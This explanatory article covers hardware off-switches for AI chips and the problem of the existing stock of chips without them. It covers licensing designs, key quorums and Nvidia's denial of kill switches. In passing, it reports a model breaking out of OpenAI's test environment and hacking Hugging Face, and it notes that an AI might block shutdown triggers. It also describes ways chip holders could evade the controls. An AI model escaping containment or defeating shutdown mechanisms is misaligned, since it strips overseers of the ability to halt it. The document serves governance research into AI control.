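# AI chips already in use without an off-switch, and what they mean for a global AI shutdown

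## AI chips, shutdown proposals and the argument from the existing stock

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Companies use these chips to create and run AI systems. Some researchers and legislators want governments to be able to halt that work in an emergency, for a long period under a treaty, or wherever someone is breaking the rules. One way to get that power would be to build an off-switch into every chip, but manufacturers have already shipped millions of chips without one. How much those chips would weaken the effect of a global off-switch, and for how many years, depends on engineering, the number of chips and, in large part, the law.

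### What the chips do

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side, while the CPU in a laptop works through its instructions a few at a time. Most of the computation in AI consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and one multiplication rarely has to wait for the result of another. AI chips are therefore far more effective than CPUs for this purpose, as Dean explained in *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which developed from chips that drew the images in video games, and Google's TPUs.

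One chip is much too small for the largest AI systems. Operators put several in a server, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with very fast links, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Thousands of chips can then work on one problem more or less as a single machine. The data centre supplies the electricity and removes the heat. A whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

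AI chips do two jobs: training models and running them. An AI model is a computer program, usually one that a computer has produced by learning from data, and training is that learning. The model starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set roughly at random. The chips feed it examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a file. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that this file takes up about one terabyte for the largest models whose weights anyone can download. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means loading the file onto chips and computing answers to whatever users type, without changing the weights any further.

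Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A company with millions of customers still spends a huge amount on chips, because it runs many copies at once. The places able to run a model are therefore "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than the places able to produce it, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues about cutting the power to a runaway system. Stopping training would require reaching a modest number of very large sites, while stopping an existing model would require reaching every place that might have a copy of the file and a few chips to run it.

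### Measuring computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is often confusingly abbreviated to FLOPS. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

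DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. If each H100 achieves 40% of its peak, the share Dean assumes in his forecasts, it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the training run needs 10^10 chip-seconds. That would take more than 300 years on one H100 and under twelve days on 10,000 of them.

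Chips also vary widely in computing power, so a simple count is misleading. Analysts usually convert the count to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a company with one million TPUv7s and half a million H100s owns 1.5 million chips but 2.8 million H100e. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. H100e works well for estimating the world total, but it is a poor predictor of how fast a particular cluster will train a particular model.

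### Why chips look like a good point of control

AI needs chips, data, algorithms and trained models. Only the chips are physical objects, and the rest is information that people can copy and hide. Barnett argues that once others know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, even if that is true.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses three adjectives from earlier literature to describe how chips are different. Computing power is detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. At the figure of about one kilowatt per H100e that Dean estimated for data centres in 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100e draws around 100 megawatts, and large facilities already have meters. A meter reading alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Computing power is also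 excludable, because a seller or a government can keep chips from a buyer, as the United States has tried to do with exports to China since October 2022. Finally, it is quantifiable, because FLOP are a rough proxy for what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act already uses this proxy to set additional duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. According to Dean, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of its part of the market, and SK Hynix, which makes the fast memory that AI chips need, had about 60% of its part. A handful of firms supply the most specialised machines and materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors would do better to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may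 be hard to find, and several modest ones may be able to share a training run over a network.

These measures work best for chips that have not left the factory. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that manufacturers have already sold. A rule about how to build chips is even more limited, because it applies to factories from the day it takes effect and does not, by itself, affect chips already installed in data centers.

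### What a shutdown is supposed to do

Shutdown-based governance covers any rules that depend on the ability to halt the training or use of AI. No mechanism can do this for AI as a whole (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026), though individual companies can stop their own servers and are experimenting with faster ways to do it. People use "kill switch" for anything from a line in a company's emergency plan to a circuit on a chip. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event, and describes possible versions at every layer of AI technology. Proposals differ in what they would stop, so a tool that suits one can be useless for another.

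An emergency halt is meant to stop a system that is already doing damage. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company's staff would carry out the order. Days before he introduced it, a model had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Speed matters most in an emergency halt, and the model may be running on few chips or in places its developer does not control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat this as a separate problem from a planned halt. They think shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly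 straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

A lasting pause under an international agreement instead targets the training of more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to forbid large training runs until the world can develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at all cognitive tasks) safely, which they think might take decades. People could go on using today's models. A pause of this sort can start slowly, but it needs near-complete coverage and a way to prove it, because each government will suspect the others of keeping chips back.

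The remaining kind of shutdown disables a violator's chips and leaves everyone else's running. James Petrie makes the clearest technical case for it in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which addresses chips that are stolen, smuggled or used by their owners without authorisation. The holders of these chips will not cooperate, and the authorities may not know where the chips are, so they cannot rely on sending someone to unplug them. Petrie would design each chip to stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission to run. He intends the design for upcoming generations of chips.

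Of these proposals, only Petrie's requires a switch in the chip. Lieu's bill works through the company, and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant controls to take over some of the inspectors' work. Still, an off-switch in every AI chip in the world would be useful both in an emergency and under a treaty, because whoever controlled the permissions could stop chips without finding them first. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips with such an operating licence in 2024. Equipping every chip would be difficult. According to Axios, the center said that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge ones carried the mechanism.

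### The argument from the existing stock

Call any AI chip without an on-chip off-switch a legacy chip, however new or powerful it is. A top-of-the-range accelerator that leaves the factory tomorrow without a switch is a legacy chip too, so the stock is still growing. The argument then runs:

1. Almost no AI chip in use has an on-chip off-switch, and nobody can easily add one.
2. These chips will stay in use for years after switchable chips appear.
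3. The legacy chips that remain will be enough for the activity that a shutdown is meant to stop.
4. Nobody can stop them in other ways.

Therefore an off-switch that the law requires only in new chips cannot deliver a global shutdown for years.

The conclusion is about delay, so somebody who accepts it can still think the switch is worth building, and may even see it as a reason to start sooner. However, all four premises have to be true over the same period. If legacy chips last ten years but after three there are too few left to be dangerous, the argument would support a delay of three years.

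Premise 1 makes one claim about what chips contain and another about what engineers could add. NVIDIA, the largest supplier, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Whether engineers could add an off-switch is less settled. Before his design for future chips, Petrie had proposed putting one in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, using security hardware that chips already have.

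The period in premise 2 begins only when chips with an off-switch go on sale, so the time needed to develop them must be added to it. Ansari cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become sufficiently widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years from the decision to start. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes close to stating the first two premises outright. He expects chips already in circulation to keep working for "a substantial transition period", during which a significant fraction of the world's computing power would lie outside any hardware-based rules.

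Gomes does not think this is fatal. If every new accelerator carries the mechanism, the ungoverned fraction shrinks as new chips are added, and he points to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which allowed years of transition. Scher and colleagues consider much the same reply and reject it because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If the world's computing power grows tenfold and no legacy chips are retired, the legacy share falls from 100% to 10% while the legacy stock stays the same size. The two sides disagree about whether the share or the size of the stock matters.

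That depends on premise 3, and so on the type of shutdown. A ban on frontier training fails if a violator can gather tens of thousands of legacy chips, while an attempt to stop one dangerous model from running can fail because of a few. The number of chips needed also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This range is so wide that the date at which any fixed stock becomes sufficient is very uncertain.

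Premise 4 covers everything that can be done to a chip from outside, namely cutting its power, its network connection or its operators' access at the data centre. Barnett observes that governments that had agreed on a halt could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check. This would not require a switch inside the chip. Colgan and colleagues looked at a more urgent case, in which American officials learn that a system has escaped its operator's control and want to cut the electricity at once. They found that neither federal nor state authorities could legally do so quickly, and that backup generators might keep the site running anyway.

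## What an off-switch for AI chips is and how one would work

A kill switch can act at any level of AI technology, from the chip to the network. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever has technical control at that level doesn't have to be the technology's developer or owner. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it still unclear from lawmakers' proposals who would activate the switch and what it would shut off. The argument about legacy chips needs a much narrower term than "kill switch", because a chip without its own switch can still be easy to unplug.

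An on-chip off-switch is a mechanism inside a chip that lets someone other than the chip's holder decide whether the chip may compute, and that the holder cannot override. The holder is whoever possesses and runs the chip. Because the switch acts inside the chip, it works wherever the chip is.

"Cannot override" is a matter of degree, since any lock can be broken with enough effort. For a shutdown, the lock needs to stop a holder from unlocking chips in bulk. Petrie, for example, aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a more modest goal than protecting every chip.

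### Borderline cases

Location verification tells an authority roughly where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark, though a slow reply proves very little. Using several landmarks narrows down the region. Location verification is not an off-switch, because the chip keeps computing whatever the result.

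Location verification would become an off-switch if a chip also had to go into a restricted mode unless it could confirm through a landmark that it was somewhere permitted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this location restriction, as distinct from location verification. Whoever runs the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by not answering it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes firmware of this sort, which would make a chip inoperable after an unauthorised move or when its licence ran out.

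Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and what software it is running, and an auditor can learn a lot from that. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that it does not prevent a developer from running different software. An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence until it had seen a satisfactory attestation, but the off-switch would then be the licence, with attestation only providing evidence for the renewal decision.

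A software subscription that expires is not an off-switch, because if a data centre's management software stops working, the operator can install another program and run the chips as before. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a commercial precedent for licensing, is closer to one. Customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of an Intel processor, so the restriction is in the hardware and Intel decides when to lift it. But the processor still computes without those functions. The product shows that a chip company can sell hardware with a lock in it, though not that customers would accept a lock on the whole chip.

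When a cloud firm cuts off a customer, the effect on that customer is the same as if the chips had been switched off, but the firm still holds the chips and can rent them to somebody else a minute later. Cutting off access is a control that an operator has over its own site, like cutting the power, and it works just as well on legacy chips.

The hardest case is a TPU that never leaves Google's buildings, because Google both designed the chip and holds it. Suppose the chip contained a circuit that halted it on a signed command, and Google had the only signing key. The mechanism would be inside the chip, but only the holder could use it, so the third condition would fail. A government could order Google to stop the chip but would depend on Google to obey. If the government had the key instead, the same chip would have an off-switch. Whether a chip has an off-switch therefore depends partly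 on who has the keys, which nobody can tell by examining the hardware.

An off-switch could also slow a chip down rather than stop it completely. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown disables harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose restricting the fast memory that AI calculations depend on. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, reducing one such memory resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, and the extra circuitry was negligible. A smaller cache mainly slowed the processing of a user's prompt, while a slower cache mainly slowed the writing of the answer. Throttling could be very useful against a suspicious program on an otherwise honest operator's machines. It is weaker as a way of enforcing a ban, because five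 chips slowed by 80% can still do the work of one at full speed.

### Stop signals and expiring permissions

Engineers could build the switch in two ways. A chip with a stop-signal switch computes until it receives an order to halt. A chip with a permission switch computes only as long as it keeps receiving permission, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. The two behave much the same while everybody cooperates, but if no message arrives, only the permission chip halts.

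A holder who wants to keep computing has a strong reason to block any order to shut down. Petrie chooses permission that expires because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. Petrie and colleagues go further and call expiring licences the only reliable way to build any remote off-switch, since the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device. Signing a shutdown order prevents forgery, but the holder can still block the order. Ma and Forzani's throttle has the same weakness if it relies on an outside trigger. They want the chip to check the trigger's signature, and they acknowledge that people or an AI model may try to block the trigger.

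If the network fails, chips that need permission to run will stop, including those of honest customers. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning other delivery routes, such as satellite links or a storage device carried into the building. Licences are small files, so they can reach a data centre that has no internet connection.

The more serious drawback for a shutdown is delay, because the authority stops the chips by not renewing their licences and must wait for existing ones to expire. Petrie and Aarne give three months as an example renewal period, which would be acceptable for a treaty that phases in a pause but too slow to stop a system that is already doing damage. Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more work for operators. To avoid that extra work, they suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, which could feed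 licences into an isolated data centre without letting anything out.

If a licence allows a set number of operations rather than a length of time, its holder can leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. A secure clock in the chip would prevent this, but the clock would also have to be trustworthy.

A stop signal works much faster than an expiring licence if it gets through. Ma and Forzani's simulated chip settled at its lower speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A manufacturer could put both mechanisms in one chip, with the signal for sites that are still connected and the expiring licence for the rest.

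### Petrie's embedded off-switch, step by step

O'Gara and colleagues divide any licensing mechanism into a licence, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and an action that limits the chip when the licence runs out. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025, Petrie fits the meter and the limiting action into a tiny circuit called a security block, together with the means of checking a licence. He then scatters thousands of these blocks across the chip. Each one works independently, as follows:

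1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the piece of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably by way of the holder, to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid for that nonce only, and sends it back.
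4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is wired permanently into its circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

The method relies on public-key cryptography, in which one key makes signatures and a different key checks them. The checking key cannot make signatures, so the chip contains no secret that would let its holder forge a licence. The holder can relay and read all the messages without gaining any control.

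The random number prevents reuse. Without it, a holder could save one genuine licence and feed it to the chip for ever. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so there are about 3 × 10^38 of them. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use up fewer than 4 × 10^12. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then about 10^-26. (Petrie gives 10^-25, apparently because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

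Each block has to control something essential to the chip, such as part of the circuit that adds numbers, or a junction that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Breaking even one of these makes the computation faulty. An attacker would have to get past a great many separate blocks without damaging the working parts beside them, whereas an attacker on a computer system normally has to succeed only once and the defender every time. Petrie would also mix several designs on one chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that one unexpected discovery would not defeat them all.

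The hardware would take up little of the chip. Each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, most of them for the signature check, which uses about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would occupy about 0.5% of its area. This is an estimate from transistor counts, and nobody has yet laid out such a chip. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the physical design, and a flaw in them could lock out legitimate users. Each round of licensing would also send about ten kilobytes of random-looking data out of the building, which the operator of an isolated data centre may not like. A link that only brings licences in would not be enough for this design, because the nonces have to be sent out first.

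### Firmware licensing and FlexHEG

Petrie's earlier firmware design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), is simpler. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number, a number of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. The firmware accepts the file only if the identity number matches, the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used, and the signature is genuine. It then counts down the cycles and halts the chip at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

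This design needs no nonces, so the regulator can issue licences well in advance, but holders can also stockpile them to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests demanding proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The greater weakness is that the design relies on a single mechanism. He says the system is susceptible to physical attack, although he expects attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. But he thinks engineers could have a proof of concept in three months, a more robust version in six and a deployed system within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. He admits that these are rough guesses, since chip companies do not publish the details needed for firmer estimates.

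The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is far more ambitious. Petrie and colleagues set out the general scheme in a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and could see and block the data and instructions going in and out.

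An off-switch is only one possible setting of a FlexHEG chip. At one extreme, the chip has no off-switch, and its guarantee processor only produces evidence that the holder can show to others, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP. At the other extreme, the chip needs an unexpired licence for any use, which Petrie and colleagues call a remote off-switch. Between these are rules that stop some work and allow the rest, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The parties sign these rules in advance, and the chip then enforces them without further orders. Such rules meet the definition of an off-switch if somebody other than the owner controls them.

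The enclosure may also contain a mechanism that protects the off-switch by permanently disabling the chip if somebody breaks in. This mechanism is not itself an off-switch, and Petrie and colleagues would keep it entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

A switch that can distinguish one kind of work from another would be much more useful than one that stops everything, but much harder to build. Petrie and Aarne describe an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million. The separate tasks they list add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing systems. Otherwise, it would have to wait until chip designers included the parts themselves. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an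 H100 and its immediate neighbours would use about 3% of the H100's computing power.

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | All work on the chip | All work on the chip | All work, or only what the rules forbid |
| Resistance to tampering | Weakest, since it relies on one mechanism | Thousands of independent circuits | Depends on the enclosure and one guarantee processor |
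| Cost | Engineering time, no new hardware | About 0.5% of an H100's area, plus design work | $10 million to $100 million to develop, plus enclosures |
| Readiness | About a year, on Petrie's estimate | Years of design and manufacture | Two to four years if integration is easy, otherwise longer |

It is not obvious which hardware design is stronger. Ansari observes that embedded blocks have no single tamper-proof boundary. FlexHEG's enclosure is easier to harden, but it makes the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne concede that national governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they do not know what doing so would cost per chip. A manufacturer could use both designs together.

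Neither is close to being a product. Ansari classes both as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this covers only a small part of the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button", treats FlexHEG as a concept and recommends pursuing simpler licensing in parallel. That seems sensible, particularly since the authoriser could use much the same system for both. Petrie intended his firmware licences to carry over to later hardware unchanged.

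### Who holds the keys

A "centralised" off-switch centralises the power to sign licences. The chips can be anywhere and the licences can reach them by any route, so no central computer needs a connection to every chip. In Petrie's firmware proposal, the chipmaker could even distribute the licences from its own servers.

Petrie would give that power to a regulator, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest: refusing a customer a licence brings bad publicity. But if the switch is in firmware, the chipmaker could still bypass it, because it signs the firmware and could sign a version without the licence check. A firmware switch therefore would not give a government sole control.

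The alternative to a single authority is a quorum, in which several parties each hold a key and a licence is valid only with signatures from enough of them. If there are *n* parties and the chip requires *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Losing that many keys has the same effect as refusing, while a thief needs *k* keys to keep chips running without permission. With five parties:

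| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips | Stolen keys that defeat the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

For a global shutdown, the choice of *k* determines who can switch off whose chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, as a protection against abuse. Disabling anybody's chips would then take a consensus among those states, so none of them could be stopped against its will, because each could keep licensing its own chips. If every state has to sign, any one of them can switch off all the others' chips by refusing to sign. With only two parties, say the United States and China, these are the only two options.

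Under the study's preferred arrangement, the chips' rules would expire every few months. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to agree to replace the rules, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, could extend the existing ones. If negotiations broke down, the chips would keep running under the old rules. This avoids part of the problem, because otherwise a state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign anything.

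If the rules are easy to extend, the danger is instead that a few approvers might agree to stricter rules in public and then quietly extend the old ones for some of their own data centres. The chips could attest which version they were running, but a government could claim that some were missing and could not report. Another remedy would be to keep each signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could secretly sign two conflicting versions. The study leaves the details of this to further research.

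It also considers accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should perhaps go ahead only if all the major parties consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only the chips used for research, while those running finished models fell back on a permanent set of minimum permissions. Petrie and colleagues compare this minimum, the baseline ruleset, to a bill of rights. It might, for example, allow any computation on a sufficiently small cluster. The baseline would limit what an abusive authority could do to ordinary users, but it would also limit the off-switch. A finished model may need only a few chips, and nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the permissions because holders would have no obligation to update them.

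Losing the signing keys is most dangerous in Petrie's embedded design. If every copy were lost, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out and never start again, because the matching public keys are part of the circuit. He recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Theft is also harder to repair because the public keys are fixed. A thief with enough keys could issue unlimited licences, and the authoriser could not make the chips reject them. Using different keys for different batches of chips would at least limit the damage to one batch.

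FlexHEG can recover from stolen keys more easily, because an update can change the list of approvers. If someone steals two keys in a system that requires three of five, the other three approvers can replace the stolen keys before the thief gets a third. A thief who gets three keys can sign updates too.

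## Whether chips already in use have an off-switch or could be given one

The first premise of the argument about legacy chips is that almost none of the AI chips in use has an on-chip off-switch, and that nobody can easily add one. The main evidence that the chips lack an off-switch is Nvidia's denial that its chips have one, which the Chinese government has openly doubted. The claim that nobody can easily add one is weaker, because recent Nvidia chips already contain most of the parts an off-switch would need.

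### Nvidia's denial and the dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a GPU, for the Chinese market, to stay within American limits on chip exports. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security controls. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips.

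Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that, days after the regulator's announcement, the company published the broader denial quoted earlier, which also covers kill switches. Even so, the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster claimed that Nvidia could achieve "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

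The regulator's claim was weaker than the broadcaster's, since a company can develop a technology for disabling chips without putting it in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The summons therefore does not imply that officials had found anything. CPO Magazine noted at the time that there was no public evidence for the accusation. But Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, so it would have denied a backdoor whether or not there was one.

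Nvidia's denial matters more for some kinds of switch than for others. A hidden permission switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its licence, is very unlikely, because chips in isolated data centres would have stopped when no licence arrived and their operators would have noticed. A hidden stop-signal switch, which stops the chip only when it receives a signal, could go unnoticed for years. To judge whether a chip has one, outsiders have to rely on Nvidia's word or examine the chip.

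Even if Nvidia had secretly built a remote off-switch into its chips, it would be a poor basis for a global shutdown. The chips' holders might block the stop signal, and governments can't write a treaty around a mechanism that Nvidia says does not exist.

Nvidia's denial also covers only its own chips. Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei make AI chips too, and outsiders cannot tell from Nvidia's statement whether those chips have an off-switch.

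### What an outside examination can find

Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied the H100's security system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), looking for ways customers' data might leak. They did not test for an off-switch, but their work shows how much an outsider can learn about the system.

The H100 has several small security processors, and Nvidia does not publish their firmware. The team therefore recorded the messages between these processors and Nvidia's driver, the program a computer uses to control its GPU, and compared them with Nvidia's patents. Some basic facts remained unclear, such as which processor handles attestation. Nvidia had named one in a talk and another in its patents.

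They also scanned the chip's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the hardware. Their program read a 16-megabyte region four bytes at a time, for a total of about 4.2 million reads. In the chip's ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80% returned an error code. In its most protected mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error code, but 1,042 locations still returned a non-zero value. Nvidia has not published what each register does, and the team called on the company to explain why these remain visible.

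None of the flaws that Gu and colleagues reported to Nvidia points to a kill switch. One flaw is that some messages between the computer and the GPU carry unencrypted labels, which an attacker could alter to repeat, reorder or drop commands. But a study of this sort could easily miss a dormant kill switch, because the GPU has closed firmware and undocumented registers. Publishing the firmware would help, though a sceptical government might then ask whether a switch was hidden in the circuits underneath it.

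### What recent chips do contain

Since 2023, Nvidia has sold GPUs with a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter the data being processed. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, was the first GPU family to have one. The mode is intended for cloud customers, who have to run confidential work on somebody else's machine.

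This is a promising starting point for an off-switch because the design already treats the chip's holder as a possible attacker. However, it protects only secrecy and integrity. Gu and colleagues note that it does not guarantee the chip will stay available, so whoever controls the host computer can stop the GPU at will. An off-switch would have to let someone outside stop the GPU and prevent the host from undoing the shutdown, which none of the existing features does.

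**Signed firmware.** When an H100 starts up, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature from Nvidia, and it will not start without one. O'Gara and colleagues regard this check, known as secure boot, as closely related to licensing, since the chip already won't run under certain conditions. But secure boot checks only that the firmware came from Nvidia, so a genuine copy passes every time for the life of the chip, no matter who has it.

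Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each of these GPUs during manufacture. The key by itself only proves a chip's identity, but a licensing system needs something like it to stop a holder from using one licence on thousands of chips.

In a process called attestation, the chip can sign a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A program called a verifier compares these with reference values from Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates that vouch for the chip. Nvidia could make a particular chip fail this test by revoking a certificate, which is the closest the present system comes to refusing a chip remotely. But the chip would still work. The verifier runs on the user's side, the user decides what to do with the result, and the owner can run the chip with the protected mode turned off.

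According to Ansari, the H100 already tracks its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. A licensing scheme could use these counters to meter the chip's use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the chip's holder is hostile.

**Fleet monitoring.** In 2025 NVIDIA announced software that lets a data centre's operator monitor the temperature, power use and errors of its GPUs, and repeated that the chips have no kill switches or hardware tracking. The software, Fleet Intelligence, can now also verify where chips are, which was one of the Chinese regulator's concerns, but it is a program that the operator installs on the host computer. It reads data, and NVIDIA says it does not change the host's configuration.

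According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was largely optional until 30 November 2026. Nvidia then announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs to AI developers. An operator that removes the software may get into trouble with Nvidia, but its chips will keep computing.

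Support for these features varies between generations:

| Nvidia generation | Trusted execution environment on the GPU | Fleet Intelligence monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) and earlier | No | Not supported | Not supported |
| Hopper (H100, H20) | Yes, but with limited support for several GPUs at once | Yes | Not supported |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
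| Vera Rubin | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs | Yes | Yes |

The "not supported" for Hopper in the last column applies only to this product. Hopper chips can produce attestation reports by other means, and Gu and colleagues extracted such reports from an H100. The entry for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, refers to a rack-sized system that, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This greatly helps anyone who wants to prove what a whole cluster is computing, but it matters less for an off-switch, which can stop chips one at a time.

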